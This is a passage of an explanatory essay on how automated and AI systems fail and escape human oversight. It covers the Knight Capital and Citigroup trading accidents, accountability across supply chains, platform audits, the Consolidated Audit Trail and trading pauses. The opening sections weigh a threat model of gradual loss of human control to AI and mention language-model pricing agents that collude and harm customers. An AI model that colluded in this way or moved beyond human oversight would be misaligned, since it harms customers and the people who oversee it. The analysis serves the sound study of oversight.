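Kulveit and colleagues reply that caution will become a greater disadvantage as AI systems improve. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to faster rivals, and a country that does so will fall behind militarily. Laws could require human oversight, but the more they reduce profits, the harder companies will try to get around them.

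The pricing experiments give this reply some support. In the simulations by Bichler and colleagues, language model agents earned more than slow-learning rivals, so a seller would have had a reason to adopt them. But most of that advantage disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. Competition therefore favors automation much more in some markets than in others. The pressure to automate is probably weakest where one mistake can destroy a firm, because a firm with better control may outlast a faster one.

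The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of these scenarios. Governments could interrupt that progress by agreeing to slow AI development, for example, although the same competition would make such an agreement hard to reach.

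### Would people notice and stop it?

The second premise has the best evidence behind it. In the Flash Crash, each market maker that withdrew was protecting itself, and together they left sellers without buyers. Collusive pricing differs from the catastrophic scenario, though, because high prices harm customers but benefit the sellers, who have no reason to stop. A catastrophe would also harm the people who own the companies and run the governments, so they would want to prevent it.

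Wanting to prevent catastrophic failure may not be enough, because if only one company stopped automating, it would lose business without changing the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Governments might respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would leave them dependent for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. It is uncertain whether this would weaken democracy. The comparison with oil states supports the concern, but citizens of an established democracy would already have courts, elections and a free press, which they could use before losing their economic power.

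A more hopeful objection is that AI agents could make oversight easier if they reliably do what people want. Scattered diagnostic data slowed Microsoft's engineers during the November 2026 outage, and agents could search such records much faster. They could also compare the behaviour of thousands of pricing programs, which no team of human auditors has time to do.

An agent can serve its owner perfectly while the market as a whole causes harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests differ. Kulveit and colleagues expect that humans who review AI decisions will need still more AI to understand them. That need does not show that oversight would get worse overall, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. The effect on oversight depends largely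 on whether the overseeing agents work for the public or for the companies they examine, and on whether anyone has the authority to act on what they find.

### Would the harm last?

So far, people have quickly reversed large failures of algorithmic systems. Prices recovered from the Flash Crash the same afternoon, and the longest outage that Huang and colleagues found lasted about three days.

These recoveries are reassuring about failures of the same kind, but they all relied on conditions that people would lose under the third premise: engineers understood enough of the system to repair it, they had the authority to switch parts off, and the rest of society kept working in the meantime. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe.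 On that path, quick recoveries in the early years would be weak evidence that society could recover from the critical event. A world on this path and a safe world would look alike for a long time, so supporters of the argument need to name measurable signs of weakening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised.

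Slow drift is harder to detect because it causes no outage, as the petrol stations show on a small scale. In the 2021 draft, margins rose by about 3.2 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. Drivers could see every price, but economists needed three years of nationwide data to connect the increase with pricing programs. Still, a few cents a litre is far from the end of human control, and a government could ban the software or cap the price to reverse the increase.

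The harm would become irreversible only if AI systems kept running after people tried to stop them or could no longer maintain them. Today they depend on people to operate power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Critch's scenario therefore requires industries that can sustain themselves without human labour. Until such industries exist, companies that let their workers and suppliers come to serious harm would also damage themselves.

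## How human operators lose control and who is responsible

Companies that automate a process usually keep people on hand to step in when the software fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this job, because it leaves them the rarest and hardest cases and takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them.

### Why taking over is hard

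Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators, who had to watch the automatic controls and take over if something went wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. The process is also probably behaving oddly when the operator has to take over, so controlling it needs more skill than usual. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over within a minute knows much less about the state of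 the process.

Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments have found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators copy readings into a log, but people can do that without taking in the numbers. And if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

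She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. For processes that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

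The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it does not measure how quickly operators lose their skills. It also deals with a single plant, whereas in a distributed algorithmic system, an alert and well-practised operator may still be unable to see the failing part or switch it off. Regulators' orders on two trading accidents describe in detail what the people involved could see and do.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

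Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had prepared software for it. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

The new software ran on Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete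 the old function at the same time, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers.

When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that it had filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

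| Who could have stopped it | What they could see | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician checking the installation | One server without the new code, but Knight required no such check | Up to five days |
| Staff who received automatic emails | 97 messages that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | 89 minutes before the market opened |
| Senior staff watching the firm's positions | A fast-growing position in an account that mixed trades from several sources | The 45 minutes of trading |
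| Technology staff | A router sending orders they could not explain | The 45 minutes of trading |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The account in the third row had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and its figures were delayed when trading was heavy.

The technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This is a normal first step after a failure, but it caused incoming orders to set off Power Peg on those servers too. Bainbridge's argument fits this case well, since the staff had to diagnose a function that the firm had not used for nine years. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance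 on when to do so.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

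The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. Its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. One warning should have given the order's total value, but it listed the value as not found because the same market data was missing.

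The trader could have cancelled everything but instead overrode the warnings that could be overridden. Limits that nobody on the desk could override removed $248 billion of orders. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading program rejected another $7 billion and started selling at 08:56:40. While it ran, its automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.

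By the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage could have been much worse, because $24.6 billion of orders had passed every control, but the program was set to spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake.

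| Who could have stopped it | What they could see | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| The trader, before sending the order | A misleading value, 18 of 711 warnings, and a box showing $196 billion | No deadline; the trader took under three minutes |
| The desk monitoring the program | 284 alerts about very large orders, plus notices of suspended ones | Almost 14 minutes |
| A separate risk team | A few alerts, because its software had filtered out most of them | Almost 14 minutes |
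| The trader, while the program was selling | A risk screen showing the firm $800 million short when it should have been $1.075 billion long | Noticed at 09:07, cancelled three and a half minutes later |

The desk in the second row normally looked after outside clients' orders, but it had taken over the monitoring at 08:48 because the usual team was on leave. When the market dropped, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, although the alerts that explained it were in their own monitoring application. The risk team emailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

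The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) criticises Citigroup for testing its trading systems one by one and never running a test that followed an order through all of them. Such a test might have shown that a very large order could get through every stage.

Bainbridge's argument fits this case less closely, because the trader was doing routine work and did not have to take over from a machine. But Bainbridge had warned that too many flashing red lights confuse an operator, and a list of 711 warnings that one click could dismiss had the same defect. Two monitoring teams also missed the problem, and the person who made the mistake found it. This supports *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which responds to Bainbridge's paper by arguing that the variability of human behaviour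 is an indispensable asset as well as a source of error.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sloan (2024), in *Trader’s ‘fat finger’ costs Citi $79 million after U.K. fines bank*, called the episode "one of the costliest typos ever". Sloan also mentioned the weaknesses in controls that the regulators had fined the bank for, but the headline put the trader first.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. She drew the idea from histories of accidents such as Three Mile Island, which show a recognisable pattern but not how often it occurs.

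Companies sometimes have an interest in blaming the operator. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes makers of robots and self-driving vehicles who avoid liability by accusing users of misuse, and gives Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot feature as an example.

### Many hands

The alternative is to look for everyone who contributed. This leads to the many hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people or firms helped cause. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computer systems in 1996 and later updated her argument with Cooper and others.

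On her account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. In a large organisation, the person who caused the harm is often not the person at fault. The last person to act before the harm may have decided very little, while others may have made the important decisions years earlier.

Many people contributed to Knight's $460 million loss. Someone left Power Peg on the servers in 2003, and someone moved its counter in 2005. Others reused the old setting, missed a server, decided that installations needed no second check, and removed the new code during the crisis. If almost any of them had acted differently, Knight would have lost less or nothing. Yet none of these acts seems bad enough to hold one person responsible for the whole loss.

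Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at several levels. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a program, and different teams write different parts of it. The program also depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning involves more people, including those who choose the training data and those who build the general-purpose models that other companies adapt.

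Machine learning also makes it easier to treat an error as nobody's fault. Suppose a model detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised. When it misses a tumour, they can say the error falls within the expected 6%. But Cooper and colleagues argue that the people who chose to release a model with that error rate should have to answer for that choice.

They think the causes can be discovered, and they describe tracing harm to a reused model as a technical challenge that developers can address. The Knight case partly supports this view, because investigators established which server had failed and why. But in that case one firm owned the whole router, and the SEC could demand its records.

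### Chains of suppliers

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines systems that no single firm owns. In the past, a company that used another firm's code usually built it into its own product. Now it often sends data over the internet to a service that the other firm still runs and can change. A home thermostat, for example, may depend on a weather service, which depends on thermometers that belong to other people.

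When an application relies on services from several suppliers, its results are the combined work of firms that may not know of one another. If a face recognition service works badly for some groups of people, every application that relies on it will have the same bias. An application's developer may notice only that some results look wrong and be unable to tell which supplier caused them.

The path of the data can also change from one use to the next. A camera system might send pictures to one firm's service, which checks for faces. The system sends a picture to a second firm to identify the person only if the first finds a face, and a match might trigger an alert from a third. It may be clear which firms are involved only after the result appears, so an investigator who tests the system with an empty room would miss the second and third firms.

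Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see along its supply chain. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the firms one step beyond them. This weakens risk assessments, because an assessor needs to know both how a model was made and how people use it. That knowledge is split between the supplier and the customer, so in many cases nobody knows enough to judge the risk.

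Laws that give duties to a "provider" or a "user" can put them on the wrong firm. Under the draft of the EU's AI Act that Cobbe and colleagues examined, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its maker had not intended could become responsible for how the maker had trained and tested it. The customer could not meet that duty, and the maker would no longer have it. Contracts can make this worse, because large suppliers tend to offer fixed terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the service.

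The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these problems defeat real investigations. How far an actor can see along the supply chain is also partly a choice. Cobbe and colleagues suggest requiring AI suppliers to find out who their customers are and what those customers intend to do, as banks must, although this would reveal only a step or two more of the chain.

### Responsibility without tracing every cause

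Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning a duty to whoever holds a certain role. Since 2011, an SEC rule has required any broker with direct access to US exchanges to have controls that prevent erroneous orders. The SEC therefore only had to show that Knight lacked adequate controls, not which of its employees had caused the loss. It found that the firm had lacked them for more than a year before the accident. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

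British regulators did much the same with Citigroup, which the FCA fined £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. According to 11KBW (2024), the law chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

These duties assigned responsibility effectively because the firms that held them had the power to act. A broker owns its programs and is the last to handle an order before it reaches the exchange. But in a chain of AI services, the firm closest to the harm may be unable to change the model that caused it.

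Regulatory oversight did not prevent the accidents at Knight or Citigroup. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm satisfied the SEC's rule. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018.

Strict liability goes further, because it makes a firm pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. Cooper and colleagues favour putting it on the firms best placed to prevent the harm. An invented example shows the effect. A flaw in a supplier's model has a 1% chance each year of costing other firms $10 million, and $20,000 of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent an average loss of

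0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 a year,

so it is worth doing. But if the victims can prove the supplier's fault only one time in five, testing saves the supplier just $10,000 a year in compensation, and it has no financial reason to test. Under strict liability it saves the full $50,000.

The effect of liability depends on placing it on the right firm. If customers could have avoided the same loss cheaply by keeping a backup, compensating them in full would remove their reason to do so. Courts can also divide the cost, and a review on the law site Jotwell of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues lists several existing models. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible firms, which then settle the shares among themselves. Market share liability divides the cost among manufacturers by their sales when nobody can show whose product did the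 harm. The review warns that rules aimed at a single firm may be unfair, and that rules aimed at the largest suppliers may help them keep out competitors.

### Delta and CrowdStrike

The lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 update test these ideas in a case where the technical cause is well established. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and says it lost over $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's financial filings, lists computer trespass among Delta's claims.

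The table combines Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (January 2026) with The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (June 2026).

| Who sued | Whom | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | CrowdStrike | Pending; in May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed |
| CrowdStrike | Delta | Pending |
| Airline passengers | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025; the passengers appealed |
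| Airline passengers | Delta | Pending |
| CrowdStrike's shareholders | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in January 2026, but they may amend their complaint |

Almost two years after the outage, no court had decided how much of Delta's loss CrowdStrike should bear. Much of the difficulty concerns what happened after the crash. Most other airlines recovered within a few days, and United cancelled only about 1,500 flights. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help. If Delta had cancelled only as many flights as United, it would have avoided nearly four fifths of its cancellations. The airlines have different computers and schedules, so this is only a rough guide to how much may depend on Delta's own recovery.

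Under strict liability, Delta would not have to prove that CrowdStrike was careless. The court would probably still have to decide how much of the $500 million loss the update caused and how much Delta could have avoided.

Insurance has not settled such questions either. United's cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes the airline nothing for its CrowdStrike losses because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

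Passengers got help more quickly where the law gave the airline a duty regardless of fault. US airlines must refund cancelled flights whoever caused the cancellation, so the Department of Transportation could examine how Delta treated its customers without deciding who was to blame for the outage. The department closed its investigation after finding that Delta had paid refunds promptly.

Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike, a supplier to the airlines, instead of the airlines themselves. The judge dismissed the case because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. In a passage that CrowdStrike quoted in a statement, the court said it made no difference that the passengers had sued a supplier.

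## What audits can and cannot show

Courts and regulators can assign responsibility for a failure only if someone can establish what the system did. How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own staff can usually examine everything. Outside auditors and regulators get documents and some internal access, while researchers and users can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs.

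### Reading the code

An auditor who reads a program's code can see which rules it contains. X's published code, for example, lists the actions its model predicts and shows how the software combines those predictions. An auditor might also find a rule the company never mentioned.

But code alone does not let an outsider reproduce anyone's feed. The predicted probabilities come from a trained model, whose learned numbers are separate from the code. Take the two imaginary posts used earlier to compare X's weights. With a reply weight of 5.0, the holiday photo scored 0.145 and the political question 0.100, assuming a 1.5% chance of a reply to the question. If the model predicted 2.5% instead, the question would score

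4% × 0.5 + 0.5% × 1.0 + 2.5% × 5.0 = 0.150

and would come first. Someone who has the formula but not the model cannot tell which post the user saw first.

To reproduce what a user saw, someone with the model would still need the user's history and the posts available at the time. Platforms also test several versions of their software at once, so two users may get different ones. The code also does not include people's responses to it, and in the two-item popularity model, early clicks largely decided which item won.

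### Automated accounts, donated data and experiments

Auditors without inside access can create automated accounts, often called sock puppets. They give each account a profile and a script of actions, then record what the platform shows it. Because they control the accounts, they can vary one thing, such as the user's stated age, and attribute a consistent difference in the feeds to that change.

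Auditors who watch a live system can catch false claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to these accounts.

Solarova and colleagues suggest using automated accounts to check whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. Accounts with stated ages of 14–17 and 18–25 would have the same interests and use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditors would count the ads that matched those interests, and conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts received significantly fewer of them than the adults' accounts.

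Under this rule, auditors could fault a platform that obeys the law. Suppose 30% of the adults' ads match their interests, and 20% of the minors' ads match by chance. With 50 ads in each group, this gap will usually not be statistically significant, so the auditors would wrongly report profiling. With 500 ads in each group, they would usually clear the platform.

Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers script the automated accounts by intuition, that real people behave less predictably than these accounts, and that other teams often fail to replicate the results. A few hundred automated accounts cannot show how creators adapt to an algorithm.

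Real users can donate their data instead, for example by installing a browser extension that copies their feed. Donated feeds show what these users saw, including the effects of accounts they followed years ago, but not which posts the platform considered and rejected. Without a comparison group, researchers also cannot separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. Volunteers may be unusual, and there may be few of them, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

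An experiment run with the operator gives the best evidence of cause and effect, because the operator can randomly assign large numbers of users to different versions. However, the operator can also change the system during the test, as critics said Meta did in 2020, and a test on a small share of users does not show how creators respond. Operators can vary only the parts of a system they own. A stock exchange, for example, could try different rules for different shares, but it could not assign new trading programs to the firms that use it.

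### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Solarova and colleagues examined four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. In these, the accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors checked three of the Act's rules.

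| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No ads based on profiling minors | Reported checking how YouTube identifies minors, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because the European Commission had a case open |
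| No ads targeted using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted who was responsible for the data by contract | Tested whether the software blocked banned keywords |

These checks measure different things. Any platform with a working switch would pass the check on Facebook and Instagram, even if the switch hardly changed the feed. The check on YouTube might detect a switch that did nothing, but the auditors did not report how large a change they required. Blocking keywords does not stop an advertiser from reaching people with an illness through the pages they visit.

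Solarova and colleagues conclude that the audit verdicts may reflect the choice of measure more than differences in compliance. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while other platforms passed based on claims that were no easier to verify. The four reports cannot prove this, because nobody applied more than one of the measures to the same platform.

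A dispute over COMPAS, a program used in US criminal courts to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows more clearly how an audit's result can depend on the measure used. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its ratings were equally reliable for both groups.

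A program's results for two groups can be equal by one measure and unequal by another. Suppose a program rates 50 of 100 people in one group as high-risk and 20 of 100 in another, and 70% of the people rated high-risk in each group reoffend. If 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend overall, the program has wrongly rated as high-risk 15 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group, it has wrongly rated 6 of 80, or 7.5%. An auditor has to choose which of these measures should be equal, and cannot settle that choice by collecting more data.

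Timing was the other main problem. The auditors followed a standard that borrows methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods suit an approval process in an accounts department, which will probably work the same way next month. But platforms continually retrain their models and change their software, so a setting that works on the day of the check may have little effect a few weeks later. TikTok's auditors said they could not assess all the changes TikTok made to its recommender systems during the audit period.

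Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and later audits may have improved.

### Audits of whole systems

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents to find out whether anyone audits the connections between parts. They kept 58 that dealt with how AI systems fit together, and sorted the connections into three kinds: between components of one system, such as its data and its model; between a system and the people or organisation using it; and between two or more AI systems.

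About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Together they described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess. The most common quality was technical performance, and some papers that claimed to audit a system had measured only its model. Few looked at qualities specific to the connections between parts. Six documents considered compatibility (whether the parts work together), five considered completeness (which includes whether each process has everything it needs), and four considered who has the authority to make decisions.

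Davis and colleagues compare this work with aviation, where independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test for faults in the system as a whole. Most of the 58 documents involved no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Only about a quarter involved outside suppliers. One audit at the drug company AstraZeneca examined how the company's reliance on outside partners' data and models limited what the auditors could check. Even when audits covered several AI systems, developers and the firms using their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain.

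The review's database searches date from late 2024, so it misses most later work. It probably also under-represents audits that companies never publish, so it is better evidence of what researchers have neglected than of what companies do privately.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets have come closest to a complete record of a system that spans many firms. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects the history of every order for US-listed shares and options, and for shares traded outside exchanges.

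The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the Flash Crash and about four months before investigators issued their findings. Accounts of the CAT often trace it to the crash, as CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* does, but the long reconstruction that followed cannot have prompted the proposal. To reconstruct the crash, regulators had to combine records from many sources that used different formats and often lacked a common label for the same order, which is the kind of problem the CAT was meant to solve. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this process slow and prone to error. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024.

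Brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or fill an order. Each report carries an identifier, which the Consolidated Audit Trail uses to link the reports into a chain. If a broker splits an order for 700 shares between two exchanges, an investigator can trace both parts back to the original order. The older system, in which regulators ask brokers for data, covers only completed trades, so it misses the cancelled orders that would reveal spoofing.

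The CAT has grown much larger than the SEC expected. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, partly because the SEC has let the operators keep less data and process it more slowly.

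These savings make the record less useful. Regulators used to get a provisional version of the linked order histories the day after trading. They now get only the final version, on the fifth day, unless they ask for an earlier one (Brady, 2025, *Declawing The CAT*). Both schedules are too slow to help stop a crash that lasts minutes. In March 2026 the SEC also let the operators delete all data more than three years old (SEC, 2026). The US government charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, by which time a record like this could have been deleted. Investigators would probably keep their own copy of the data from such a famous day, but might not for a smaller event whose importance emerged later.

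Privacy objections have reduced the record as well. The American Securities Association, an industry group, argued that collecting investors' personal details violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American investors in 2025. In January 2026 it let the operators remove customer information altogether. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers using an anonymous identifier, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name. This seems a reasonable compromise for studying crashes, since an investigator can work out how orders interacted without knowing who placed them.

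The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not have captured the start of the Flash Crash, because it does not cover futures such as the E-mini. It also leaves out the rules that the trading programs followed, as do the order records from that day.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that own it. Firms would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and exchanges would have to meet certain clock-synchronisation rules for the first time (Katten, *Letting the CAT in*). Congress would fund the system, although the SEC recovers its budget through fees that investors are likely to end up paying. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Some conservatives had wanted to abolish the CAT, but the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback"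 (Corso, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*, 2026).

### False assurance and continuous audits

Critics of audits worry about false assurance, in which people treat a pass as proof that a system is safe. How much a pass should reassure them depends on what share of problems the audit catches. Suppose 20 of 100 platforms break a rule, and an audit catches 30% of them and never fails a platform that follows it. Of the 94 platforms that pass, 14 will be breaking the rule, so a pass lowers the risk only from 20% to about 15%. If the audit caught 90% of offenders, the risk after a pass would be about 2%. Nobody has measured what share of offenders audits under the Digital Services Act catch.

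Auditors may also have a reason to avoid thorough tests, because platforms choose and pay them. TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions when they admitted what they could not establish, so an auditor who wants to keep a client might prefer an easier test. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests.

Stricter audits do not prevent every failure. Aviation has the kind of audit regime that Davis and colleagues want for AI, yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the flight control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training for the errors it could cause. Davis and colleagues point out that such accidents are rare in aviation. That is a good reason to copy its audits, but a certified system can still fail.

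Vadlamani and colleagues propose monitoring AI systems continuously after release. Auditors would define a limit, such as a maximum error rate for any group of users, and keep estimating the risk that the system had crossed it. This would catch changes that a yearly check misses, but frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 79%, assuming the results are independent. Some statistical methods stay reliable however often the auditor tests, but they generally need more data to detect the same problem.

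The proposal is a position paper and does not test continuous monitoring on a system that spans several firms. It also states that in most settings nobody has defined safety precisely enough to monitor it. If auditors choose a poor measure, daily checks will repeatedly give them false assurance.

Checking more often also does not widen what an auditor can see. A fault that arises between two firms may not show up in either firm's records alone, and a firm usually knows little about companies more than a step or two away in its supply chain. The case for giving auditors access to records across firms is therefore strongest for failures caused by interactions between firms. The CAT shows that such access is possible when the law requires it and firms agree on identifiers, but it can take fourteen years to build. A similar record for social media or AI agents would raise much stronger privacy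 objections because it could include what people read and write.

Firms could keep a sample instead, as long as they all sampled the same events. Suppose a request passes through three firms and each keeps a random 1% of its records. The chance that all three keep their records of a given request is 1 in a million, so a failure affecting 5,000 requests would almost certainly leave no complete history. If the firms used a shared identifier to choose the same 1%, they would have about 50 complete histories of that failure. They would still probably miss a failure that affected only a handful of requests.

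## How pauses, limits and isolation contain a failure

Records of orders and requests help investigators after a failure, but during one, operators often have to act before they know the cause. They can do so only if designers have given them ways to slow the system, limit what each component can do, or isolate the damaged part.

### When a share price hits its band

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges adopted a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which stops a share from trading outside a set range around its recent price, called a price band. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band is 5% either side of a reference price for shares in the main large-company indexes and for many exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares that closed at $3 or less the day before have wider bands. The reference price is the average price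 of trades over the last five minutes, and it changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25, which puts its lower band at $23.75:

1. A big sale uses up every offer to buy down to $23.75. No exchange may trade the share below that price.
2. The remaining sellers offer their shares at $23.75, and nobody buys them immediately. This starts a 15-second "limit state".
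3. If buyers take those shares within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues.
4. Otherwise, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists it then holds an auction to set a new price.

In 2025, only 10,763 of 97,195 limit states, about 11%, turned into pauses. In the rest, buyers arrived or sellers withdrew within 15 seconds.

Because the reference price follows the market, the rule catches sudden falls but misses slow ones. If the $25 share fell by 25 cents a minute, it would reach $20 after 20 minutes. With trades spread evenly, the average over the last five minutes would then be about $20.63 and the lower band about $19.60, so the share would have lost a fifth of its value without a pause. This is why the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation crashed the market without triggering a pause. A band around the previous day's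 close would catch the slow fall, but it would also pause trading in a share that was falling for a good reason.

### Funds whose shares had no price

The bands had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when US share prices dropped sharply at the open. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 pauses that day, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares.

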